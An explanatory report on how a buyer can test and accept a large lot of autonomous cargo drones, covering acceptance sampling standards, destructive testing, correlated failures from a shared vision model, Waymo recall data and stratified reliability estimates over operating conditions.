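Monthly deliveries from a factory give the buyer more evidence than a single lot. The best-known rules for this case come from the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), or MIL-STD-105D. After the US military withdrew the MIL-STD-105 series, standards bodies kept its methods in civilian versions (Vandenbemden, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, 2026). The current international version is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), known as ISO 2859-1.

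Both standards index their plans by the AQL, short for "acceptable quality level" in the American standard and "acceptance quality limit" in the international one. It is the highest percentage of defective units that the buyer regards as satisfactory as the producer's average over many lots. Buyers easily mistake it for a ceiling on each lot. In the 1963 tables, a lot of 10,000 with an AQL of 1% normally calls for a sample of 200 and an acceptance number of 5. This plan and two stricter ones accept lots with these probabilities:

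| Defective units in the lot | 200 tested, 5 allowed (normal) | 200 tested, 3 allowed (tightened) | 59 tested, none allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99.9% | 98% | 74% |
| 1% | 98% | 86% | 55% |
| 3% | 44% | 15% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% | 1% | 5% |

Under the normal plan, a lot with a defect rate three times the AQL passes 44% of the time. The Department of Defense acknowledged in the 1963 standard that the AQL alone does not describe the buyer's protection for an individual lot. That protection comes from *switching rules*. If a buyer rejects two out of five consecutive lots, the inspectors move to the tightened plan, and they return to the normal plan only after accepting five lots in a row. A factory that averages 3% defective has about an 88% chance of triggering the switch within its first five lots, while a factory that averages 1% has about one chance in 400. On the tightened plan,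 the buyer rejects 85% of the worse factory's lots. Under the current rules, as charted in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspection stops after the buyer has rejected five lots on the tightened plan.

The producer also benefits from a run of good lots, because the buyer may then take smaller samples. The 2026 edition adds the option of skipping inspection of randomly chosen lots from producers who qualify. ISO says the scheme is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to keep its average quality at least as good as the AQL.

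That pressure depends on a continuing series of similar lots. The cargo drones are a single order, and a maker who redesigns its product every six months may not deliver ten similar lots before the next design. For isolated lots, the 1963 standard recommends choosing a plan by its *limiting quality*, the percentage of defective units at which a lot has only a small chance, commonly 5% or 10%, of passing. The plan that tests 59 units and allows no defects is of this type. An ASTM practice recommends tables of such plans to purchasers who buy lots intermittently.

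Under the 1963 standard, a producer may resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining every unit and removing or repairing the defective ones. If testing does not damage the units, this screening guarantees the buyer a low average defect rate over the long run. Suppose the buyer applies the 59-unit plan to every large lot, and the producer screens the rejected ones perfectly. Good lots pass with few defects, and very bad lots nearly all fail and come back free of defects. The buyer receives the most defects when about 1.7% of the factory's drones are defective, and even then only about 0.6% of the drones delivered are defective on average. Engineers call this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*.

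The Department of Defense later turned against the AQL, arguing in a standard on how to write specifications that fixed levels of defects imply that defects are allowable and give contractors no motive to improve. Its replacement for the sampling tables, *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996), encourages contractors to control the manufacturing process well enough to make sampling unnecessary. Where sampling remains, the buyer accepts a lot only if the random sample contains no nonconforming units. Accepted lots can still contain defects, since a lot with 1% defective passes the 59-unit test 55% of the time. A test of that size also rejects about a quarter of the lots from a producer with 0.5% defective, whose lots nearly always passed before.

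### When the test destroys the unit

Engineers call one-way vehicles, fuses and parachutes that can't be repacked *one-shot devices*. The buyer can run harmless checks on all 10,000 drones, such as weighing them, spinning their motors or powering up their cameras. But some defects appear only when a drone flies its mission or an inspector cuts it open, so each test for them uses up a unit.

ASTM's *Standard Guide for Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (2024), which reproduces the plans of MIL-STD-1916, excludes destructive tests and leaves their sampling plans to the contract. The producer cannot screen a rejected lot by testing every unit, because the tests would destroy the whole lot. The producer can rework the lot if the failures point to one replaceable part, sell it at a lower price for another use, or scrap it.

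Lot size has little effect on the sample size but a large effect on the cost per delivered unit. The table below assumes that each drone costs $5,000 and that each defective drone also loses a $4,000 crate.

| Lot size | Drones destroyed | Cost of the test | Added to the price of each remaining drone | Loss if 5% of the lot are defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 51 | $255,000 | $1,711 | $90,000 |
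| 1,000 | 57 | $285,000 | $302 | $450,000 |
| 10,000 | 59 | $295,000 | $30 | $4.5 million |

For the lot of 200, the test costs nearly three times as much as the defects it is meant to catch. The two costs are equal for a lot of about 620 drones. Below that size, a buyer who cares only about money is better off accepting a weaker claim or relying on checks that don't damage the drones. If people depend on each crate, the loss column understates the losses, and the test may be worth its cost even for a small lot.

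Destructive testing also slightly raises the defect rate of a small lot when no tested unit fails, because it removes only sound units. If 9 drones in a lot of 200 are defective, the defect rate is 4.5%. After the test destroys 51 sound drones, the rate is 6% among the 149 that the buyer receives. The effect is negligible in the lot of 10,000.

These figures favour large lots, but a large lot puts more money at risk in one decision. If the buyer treats all 10,000 drones as one lot, an unlucky sample could lead it to reject $50 million worth of drones, including good ones. Testing ten lots of 1,000 would use up 570 drones, worth $2.85 million, but the buyer could judge each month's production separately, and a rejection would affect only $5 million worth of drones. Parts and workers have probably also changed during the most of a year it takes to build 10,000 drones, which makes it harder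 to justify treating them as a single lot.

Recording the force at which a wing joint breaks, rather than only whether it held, gives more information per destroyed unit and can shrink the sample. But the calculations then depend on an assumption about how the measurements vary, and that assumption is usually least reliable for the rare weak joints. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916* allows sampling plans based on measurements only with evidence that the measurements are independent and normally distributed. Without that evidence, inspectors must count defective units instead.

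### Defect rates of mass-produced small drones

Reliable public figures are missing. Ukraine is the obvious place to look for them because its Defence Procurement Agency supplied 2.4 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). A pilot steers these drones through a video link, so they provide little evidence about learned software, but their motors, batteries and solder joints resemble those of the example.

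The most widely repeated figure is that 60% of state-bought FPV drones are unusable or need rework. It comes from Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who supplies drones to the army, as reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking* (2025). Sternenko gave no sampling method. He blamed delivery delays of one to six months and the General Staff's choice of models, neither of which is a manufacturing defect.

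A sergeant of the Third Separate Assault Brigade told LB.ua (*We have to invest our own funds*, 2025) that his unit checks every drone it receives and modifies half of them. This is better evidence than pilots' complaints because the unit examines every drone. However, the changes include swapping transmitters to suit local frequencies, so half is the share that didn't suit this brigade, and the share with bad workmanship could be much lower. Soldiers also told LB.ua about quality problems, including manufacturers who fit cheaper cameras to win on price.

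Manufacturers have a commercial interest in the failure rates they publish. In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence manufacturers' association NAUDI warned that more than 50% of low-quality cable reels break in some models of fibre-optic drone, which trail a thin cable so that the enemy cannot jam them. Censor.NET's *NAUDI has highlighted critical risks associated with procurement of fibre-optic FPV drones* does not give the number of flights behind this figure. NAUDI was objecting to a tender that it thought would favour the cheapest bidders, and the figure concerns the worst models in use.

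In the same dispute, NAUDI stated that when market participants asked the procurement agency's staff which characteristics they would check on acceptance, the staff answered "None". The agency replied, in LB.ua's *АОЗ про тендер на дрони* (2026), that the maker must supply a quality certificate for each batch and that the model must pass practical trials with soldiers at a test range before entering service. Officials added that drones with poor fibre could not reach the required speed and range.

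Under this arrangement, the seller vouches for each batch and the state tests the model. The buyer does not draw a random sample from the delivered lot in either step. Even a small sample would probably detect a problem of the size NAUDI describes. If half the reels in a lot break, five randomly chosen drones will include at least one failure 97% of the time.

Official Ukrainian sources do not establish how common defects are in delivered weapons. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *MoD Defence Procurement Agency saved nearly UAH 511 million* that a new buying procedure cut costs without compromising quality, but it gives no defect rate. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, lists among the country's unsolved problems a production control system that cannot completely rule out the supply of defective weapons. The state auditor, the Accounting Chamber of Ukraine, reported in a 2026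 information notice that it had found breaches of procurement law in more than half of the contracts with domestic drone makers that it examined, but its full conclusions are secret. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reports in *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) that interceptor drones have a mission success rate above 60%. The failed missions could be due to pilot error, weather or evasive targets as well as badly built drones.

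### Flaws that every unit shares

Acceptance sampling compares units with a specification, so it can show that a factory built its drones correctly. But a mistake in the specification, or in something copied exactly into every unit, such as the vision model, doesn't make any unit stand out. If the model confuses snow with a landing site, all 10,000 drones could still pass a test over grass. Evidence about the model has to come from testing it in more places and more kinds of weather, and a few drones may be enough for that.

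## What changes when every unit runs the same learned model?

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several units fail because of one shared flaw, such as a vision model that mistakes snow for a landing site, or one shared condition, such as fog. Sparrow and colleagues warned of such failures among machines with the same training and called them "coherent failures". They based their argument on how autonomous machines work and did not measure how often these failures happen. A buyer needs to know how much they change the number of crates that arrive and how much they weaken the evidence from test flights.

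### Two fleets that are both 95% reliable

In fleet A, some drones have loose connectors or weak batteries. Each drone has a 5% chance of failing on any flight, independently of the others. In fleet B, the hardware never fails, but the vision model cannot handle 5% of the conditions along the route, and in those conditions every drone fails. Both fleets complete 95% of their missions.

A launch of 100 drones from fleet A delivers between 90 and 99 crates about 98% of the time. A launch from fleet B delivers 100 crates on 19 days out of 20, on average, and none on the other day. A planner can make up for fleet A's failures with a few spare drones, since a launch of 90 delivers at least 80 crates more than 99% of the time. With fleet B, spare drones don't help on a day when the model fails, so the planner would do better to send half of the drones on another day or over different terrain, where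 the model may work.

The fleets can also perform very differently in a test. To show more than 95% reliability at 95% confidence, a buyer needs 59 successes in 59 flights, which fleet A has a 4.8% chance of achieving. Fleet B passes 95% of the time if the crew flies all 59 drones on one morning, but 4.8% of the time, like fleet A, if the crew draws each flight's conditions at random from the operational profile.

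A shared model makes test flights dependent only when several flights share conditions. Crews find it much easier to fly ten drones on one morning than one drone on each of ten mornings, but if all ten run the same model, conditions that make one fail will probably make most of the others fail too.

### How widely the results of a launch vary

Let *X* be the number of successes in a launch of *N* drones, each with probability *p* of success. The *intraclass correlation* *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes are within one launch. It is 0 if one drone's result gives no information about another's, and 1 if the drones always succeed or fail together.

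Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. Each drone's score then has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of drones has covariance *ρp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances:

Var(*X*) = *Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρp*(1 − *p*).

Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the share of drones that succeed:

Var(*X*/*N*) = *p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*].

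The term (1 − *ρ*)/*N* shrinks as more drones are launched, but *ρ* does not change. For 100 drones with *p* = 0.95 and *ρ* = 0, the variance is 0.0475 × 0.01, and the standard deviation is about 2 drones. With *ρ* = 0.2, the variance is 0.0475 × 0.208, and the standard deviation is about 10 drones. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the drones launched.

| Intraclass correlation *ρ* | Launch of 100 | Launch of 1,000 |
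|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between drones' failures more than doubles the spread in the number that fail in a 100-drone launch, compared with independent failures. At that correlation, the failure rate in a 1,000-drone launch is hardly more predictable.

If the drones fail independently once the conditions are fixed, *ρ* equals the variance of the success probability across conditions, divided by *p*(1 − *p*). In the earlier example, the success probability is 0.45 in fog, which occurs on one day in ten, and 0.95 otherwise. Its variance is 0.0225 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, so *ρ* is 0.25. Putting that into the formula gives the standard deviation of about 15 crates.

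The correlation does not determine how often bad days occur or how many drones fail on them. Consider two fleets with *p* = 0.95 and *ρ* = 0.2. In the first, every drone fails on about one day in 100, and 96% succeed on the other days. In the second, the success rate is 76% on about one day in five and 100% otherwise. In a launch of 100 drones, the number of successes has a standard deviation of about 10 for both fleets. A hospital that needs 80 crates from each launch would receive too few about once in 100 launches from the first fleet and about once in six from the second. In a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) similarly doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure probably varies with the input.

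### What a test flown in groups is worth

Suppose a crew makes *n* test flights in groups of *m*, and the groups fly in independently chosen conditions. The variance formula, applied to each group and averaged over the *n*/*m* groups, gives *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] for the measured success rate. With independent flights it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The grouped test is therefore about as informative as a smaller number of independent flights, the *effective sample size*:

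*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

For 120 cargo drones in 12 groups of 10, with *ρ* = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the test is worth about 32 independent flights. If every flight succeeds, 120 independent flights would show 97.5% reliability at 95% confidence, but 32 show only about 91%. The result depends heavily on *ρ*:

| *ρ* | Effective flights out of 120 | Reliability shown if none fail |
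|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 63 | 95.4% |
| 0.3 | 32 | 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 87.2% |
| 1 | 12 | 77.9% |

Larger groups add little to the effective sample size. With 12 groups and *ρ* = 0.3, it can never exceed 12/0.3 = 40, even with 1,000 drones in each group. Splitting the same 120 drones into 60 pairs would raise it to 92, enough to show 96.8% reliability, but the crew would need 60 separate sets of conditions.

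The formula is approximate here because it matches the variance of the measured success rate, while the reliability bound depends on the probability of a test with no failures. That probability also depends on how the bad days are distributed. If *ρ* is exactly 0.3, the true bound lies between about 92% and 97%, so 91% is slightly cautious. A wrong value of *ρ* would affect the bound far more than this approximation does.

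Data without failures cannot provide a value for *ρ*. If all 120 drones succeed, outcomes don't vary within groups or between them, and the usual estimate of *ρ* becomes zero divided by zero. A test with no failures is also more likely when the correlation is high. With 95% reliability, 12 groups of 10 all succeed about 0.2% of the time if the flights are independent and 54% of the time if each group succeeds or fails as one. A tester who sees no failures therefore has no grounds for assuming that *ρ* is small.

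Failures do provide some information about *ρ*. Suppose six of the 120 drones fail, each in a different group. The standard estimate of *ρ* is then about zero, and the reliability bound is about 90.4%. If all six fail in the same group, the estimate is 0.56, the effective sample size is 20, and the bound falls to about 78%. The summary "114 of 120 succeeded" does not distinguish these two results. The estimate of 0.56 is also very rough, because it depends entirely on one bad group.

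A tester who has no evidence about *ρ* can count each group as one trial. This is valid for any *ρ* if the groups fly in independent conditions, because a whole group is never more likely to succeed than one of its drones. Twelve groups without a failure then show about 78% reliability, and showing 90% takes 29 such groups. That might take 29 days of flying instead of the three the buyer had planned, but it could use as few as 29 drones.

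### Failures that have spread across real fleets

The best public evidence comes from robotaxis, because one company can run the same driving software on thousands of them and American manufacturers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Robotaxis cost far more than cargo drones, but there are no comparable public records for cheap drones and drone boats.

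On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates robotaxis. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding and wait for a reply. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest staff had to retrieve it.

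Most crossings went well. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). According to the company's filing, the first dark signals appeared at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, answers slowed, and cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

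These cars were all in the same blackout, followed the same rule about asking for confirmation, and relied on the same limited number of people to answer. On a normal evening, any one car could have crossed a dark signal with a short wait at worst. A test with ten cars would probably have missed the problem, as would one with the whole fleet during the first hours of the power cut. If the cargo drones ask a remote operator for help whenever the camera image is unclear, launching 100 into fog could produce a similar queue of requests, and half-hour flights leave little time to wait.

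Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have to free them in a certain order. That is hard if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

The damage is disputed. Waymo says that its count includes stops for ordinary traffic and that it knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars by hand. At a city hearing in March, a San Francisco supervisor said video showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

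Waymo's software recalls are closer to the example of a vision model that fails in snow. These recalls usually mean a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on construction zones, both put the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100%. The figures for the other recalls in the table come from CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

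| Flaw in the shared software | Recall | Vehicles | Incidents that led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | about 3,000 | several |
| Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | one on 20 April |
| Entering freeway construction zones | July 2026 | 3,871 | one on 11 April, five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and others |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | eight from 1 October to 6 November, three on 9 November |
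| Not staying stopped after a police hand signal | November 2026 | 4,488 | a collision on 8 May |

A defect can be present in every vehicle without causing all of them to misbehave. All 3,791 cars in the flooding recall had the flaw, and NHTSA's account describes one car that drove into a flooded section of road. The flaw has no effect in most places and on most days, so ordinary driving seldom exposes it.

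When the triggering conditions occur, several cars can fail together. Of the 13 construction-zone incidents for which NHTSA gives dates, 12 happened on two days, in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to CBS News, three robotaxis later entered the same freeway closure near Burlingame, California. A shared flaw would produce clusters like these, but an outsider can't calculate *ρ* from them because the reports count only the cars that drove into closures, not those that came to the same closures and stayed out.

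Shared software can also change suddenly. For the school-bus flaw, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists only software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November 2025. If those dates are right, a routine update gave the same defect to thousands of vehicles that didn't have it before. The company can send out repairs in the same way. It updated the cars for the construction-zone recall between 16 and 29 June 2026, and restricted the whole fleet's driving near possible floods on the day of the flooding incident.

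Updating every car fixes a fault only if the update works. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November because its cars had entered construction zones again after the company's earlier corrections, CBS News reported. Federal investigators are also examining whether the school-bus update worked, since most of the violations came after it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In the same article, Waymo says that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. That may well be true despite the recalls, because the average injury rate over many miles can be low even if the remaining failures come in clusters.

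The number of vehicles exposed to any one flaw has grown quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 Waymo vehicles in May 2025, and each of the November 2026 recalls covered 4,488. The buyer of 10,000 cargo drones would have more than twice that many copies of one model from the first delivery.

### Would different models fail separately?

The buyer could have four teams each train a model, then install each model in a quarter of the drones. Software engineers have tested a related idea, *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains that it was mostly used in safety-critical systems because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one.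 Large language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people are experimenting with the idea again.

In a mixed fleet, each drone would instead carry one model, with no voting. Like voting, this helps only if separately developed models or programs fail in different conditions.

Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically why separate development does not guarantee this. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the programs that teams might write which fail on *x*. If two teams work entirely independently, both of their programs fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the probability of a joint failure is

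E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

If failures were independent, the joint probability would be (E[*θ*])². They are independent only if *θ* is the same for practically every input, meaning that practically all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams worked separately.

Suppose that separately trained vision models fail in 5% of conditions on average. If all conditions were equally hard, two models would both fail in 0.25% of them. Now suppose that one condition in ten is snow, that half of all the models teams might train fail in snow, and that none fail in other conditions. Models still fail 5% of the time on average, but two models both fail in 2.5% of conditions, ten times as often. A majority vote among three models would fail in half of the snowy conditions, or 5% overall, the same rate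 as a single model. The formula for independent failures would give about 0.7%. In conditions where more than half of all models fail, a majority vote fails more often than a single model, and adding models makes it worse.

Littlewood and Miller extended this theory in 1989 to teams that use different methods. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ describe how hard each input is for each method, the probability that both programs fail is E[*θ*₁]E[*θ*₂] + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂). The covariance can be negative when inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. This is a reason to pair a cargo drone's camera with satellite navigation, which works over snow but fails under jamming. Two vision models trained on similar images are much more likely to have trouble with the same fields.

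In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared its output with that of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

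Of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet eight versions failed together on some inputs. If failures were independent, the chance of finding such an input in a million tests would be less than 1 in 5,000, even if every version failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did. Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion rejecting the independence model at the 99% confidence level. The students also gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

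Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The experiment covered only one problem, and most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience. It refutes the assumption that separate versions can be expected to fail independently, but several versions may still be better than one. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption at extremely low failure rates, because joint failures would be too rare to measure.

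Engineers have also used two programs to detect trouble without deciding which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnect if two programs disagree by more than a set amount, and Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs differ. A cargo drone could similarly open a parachute when two models disagree about the landing site. That would reduce the harm from some failures, but the cargo would still not arrive, and the drone would carry on as normal if both models made the same mistake.

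Recent measurements of learned models are less encouraging than the old software results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. Among the 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. After allowing for those factors, more accurate models still had more similar errors, so choosing the best models from different suppliers may give less variety than a buyer expects.

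Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models missed, so their figures measure how similar the errors are, not how often two models fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives more direct evidence of joint failure, since all 37 models it covers missed the same 160 of roughly 12,000 questions. If each model missed half of the questions independently, all 37 would almost certainly never miss the same question. Some of the 160 may have a wrong answer in the key, which would itself be a common cause of the misses.

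*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the models did differ, but voting did not always select the right answer.

All of these figures come from language models answering exam questions. Vision models on drones might share fewer errors if the teams use different cameras and fly in different countries, but they might share just as many if the teams all begin training on the same public image collections. A buyer can find out by flying the models in the same conditions and counting how often they fail together.

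### What a mixed fleet would deliver

The variance formula extends to a fleet with *K* models in equal numbers. Let *ρ*ₛ be the correlation between two drones with the same model and *ρ*ₜ the correlation between two drones with different models. Then

Var(*X*/*N*) = *p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *ρ*ₛ)/*N* + *ρ*ₛ/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*)*ρ*ₜ].

For a launch of 100 drones with *p* = 0.95 and *ρ*ₛ = 0.2, the standard deviation is 9.9 drones with one model. With four models, it falls to 5.2 if drones with different models are uncorrelated, but only to 7.9 if their correlation is 0.1. Adding more models cannot remove the variation due to *ρ*ₜ, which includes the effect of weather that would ground any drone.

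A smaller standard deviation does not always help the customer. Suppose two models each fail completely in 5% of conditions, never the same ones, and each runs on half of a fleet of 100 drones carrying one crate each. No launch loses more than 50 drones, but a hospital that needs 80 crates receives too few on 10% of days, because a failure of either model causes a shortage. If every drone ran the same model, that would happen on 5% of days. Under the same assumptions, five models would prevent the shortages, because at most 20 crates would fail to arrive on any day. Two models are enough for a customer who can manage with 50 crates but not with none.

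Using several models also makes a fleet more expensive to certify. Showing 90% reliability for each of four models takes 29 flights per model with no failures, or 116 drones worth $580,000, compared with $145,000 for one model. Each model's test also has to cover the difficult conditions. The buyer could instead fly 29 drones drawn at random from the mixed lot, but, as with a lot that mixes camera suppliers, a pass would support only a claim about the mixture as a whole.

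## How should the test conditions be chosen?

All 10,000 cargo drones carry the same vision model, so flying more of them in the same conditions adds little evidence about the model. The tester has to sample different conditions instead, including light, weather, terrain, jamming and anything else that changes what the camera records.

The choice of test conditions can change the measured reliability. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% when tested on 100 cats and 900 dogs. A customer in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, would see 90.7%.

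### The operational profile

Suppose the tester divides everything a drone may meet into *K* classes of conditions that do not overlap. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the next mission falls in class *k*, and *R*ₖ the reliability in that class. The probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ add up to 1 and form the operational profile. Mission reliability is

*R* = *p*₁*R*₁ + *p*₂*R*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*R*ₖ.

Missions within a class should be about equally hard. If "fog" includes both thin mist and dense fog, and the crew flies mostly in mist, the measured failure rate for fog will be too low. Wiesbrock recommends splitting classes until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one. He concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, but in his experiments even rough profiles did much better than none.

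Test conditions should be specified along with the probability of meeting each one in use. Developers of self-driving cars usually write down an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the car should work. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe it as an operational profile without the probabilities. The probabilities matter a great deal when performance varies between conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites scores of 90.9% and 55.2% for one language model, GPT-4o, on two reading tests. A user whose questions are nine-tenths of the easier kind would see an average score of about 87%, and one with an even mix about 73%.

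If an earlier drone flew the same routes, the buyer can estimate the profile by counting. With 20 foggy missions in a log of 200, the estimated share of fog is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 15%, provided that the missions took place on separate days. With shorter logs, the estimate depends much more on the assumptions behind it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) accounts for this with the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which in effect adds *s* imaginary missions to the log without specifying their conditions. If *m* of *M* real missions met fog, the estimated share lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*). Two foggy missions out of 20, with *s* = 2, give a range of 9% to 18%, which does not include sampling error.

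A new product has no log, so the buyer has to start from weather records, the calendar and the planned routes. The profile also depends on when people launch. A dispatcher who keeps drones on the ground in fog lowers fog's share of missions, and a hospital that orders drones mainly when snow closes the road raises snow's share. Multiplying the shares of two conditions can give the wrong share for both together, because one condition may depend on the other. If fog covers 10% of missions and snow 20%, multiplying gives 2%, but the true figure could be 6% if most of the fog comes in winter. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller states how common each condition is and how one depends on another, and an algorithm works out the combinations.

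There may be no usable records of jamming. The buyer can then ask several pilots for a low and a high estimate and calculate the reliability for each. Weather forecasts help mainly with particular launches, since the planner can put tomorrow's expected weather into the same formula.

### An estimate from three conditions

Suppose a crew flies 100 cargo drones in each of three conditions, and the buyer expects 70% of missions on clear days, 20% at dusk and 10% in fog.

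| Condition | Share of missions | Failures in 100 flights | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 2 | 1.4% |
| Dusk | 20% | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fog | 10% | 40 | 4.0% |
| All missions | 100% | | 7.0% |

Weighting the success rate in each condition by that condition's share of operational flights gives an estimated reliability of 93%. The unweighted success rate is 250 out of 300, or 83%, because a third of the test flights were in fog, which is less common in operation. Statisticians call each condition a *stratum* and the weighted figure a *stratified estimate*. Its variance is the sum of *p*ₖ²*R*ₖ(1 − *R*ₖ)/*n*ₖ over the strata, where *p*ₖ is the stratum's share of operational flights, *R*ₖ is the reliability in that stratum, and *n*ₖ is the number of test flights in it.

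Here the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and the usual normal approximation gives a 95% lower bound of about 91%. That approximation may be inaccurate with only two failures on clear days. A cautious tester can calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound for each condition, giving each a third of the 5% risk, and combine the three. The result is valid whatever the true rates are, but it is stricter than necessary, with a lower bound of only 86.5%.

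If fog actually makes up 20% of missions and clear days 60%, the failure rate becomes 1.2% + 1.6% + 8.0% = 10.8%. Reliability falls to 89.2%, and the same drones with the same test results miss the requirement. In general, moving a share *δ* of missions from condition *a* to condition *b* changes reliability by *δ*(*R*_b − *R*_a), so each percentage point of fog that replaces clear weather lowers reliability by 0.38 points. More test flights don't reduce the error from assuming the wrong mix of conditions. It is therefore worth listing the rate for each condition beside the total on the certificate, so that a buyer with a foggier route can recalculate the total.

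### Dividing the flights among the conditions

The 300 flights cost $1.5 million, or 3% of the lot's price. The standard error is smallest when *n*ₖ is proportional to *p*ₖ√(*R*ₖ(1 − *R*ₖ)), a rule called *Neyman allocation*. This rule assigns more flights to conditions that are common or whose outcomes are hard to predict. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing the flights.

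| Clear / dusk / fog | If 10% of missions meet fog | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 / 60 / 30, in proportion to missions | 1.32 | 2.01 |
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| 146 / 81 / 73, Neyman allocation | 1.16 | 1.47 |

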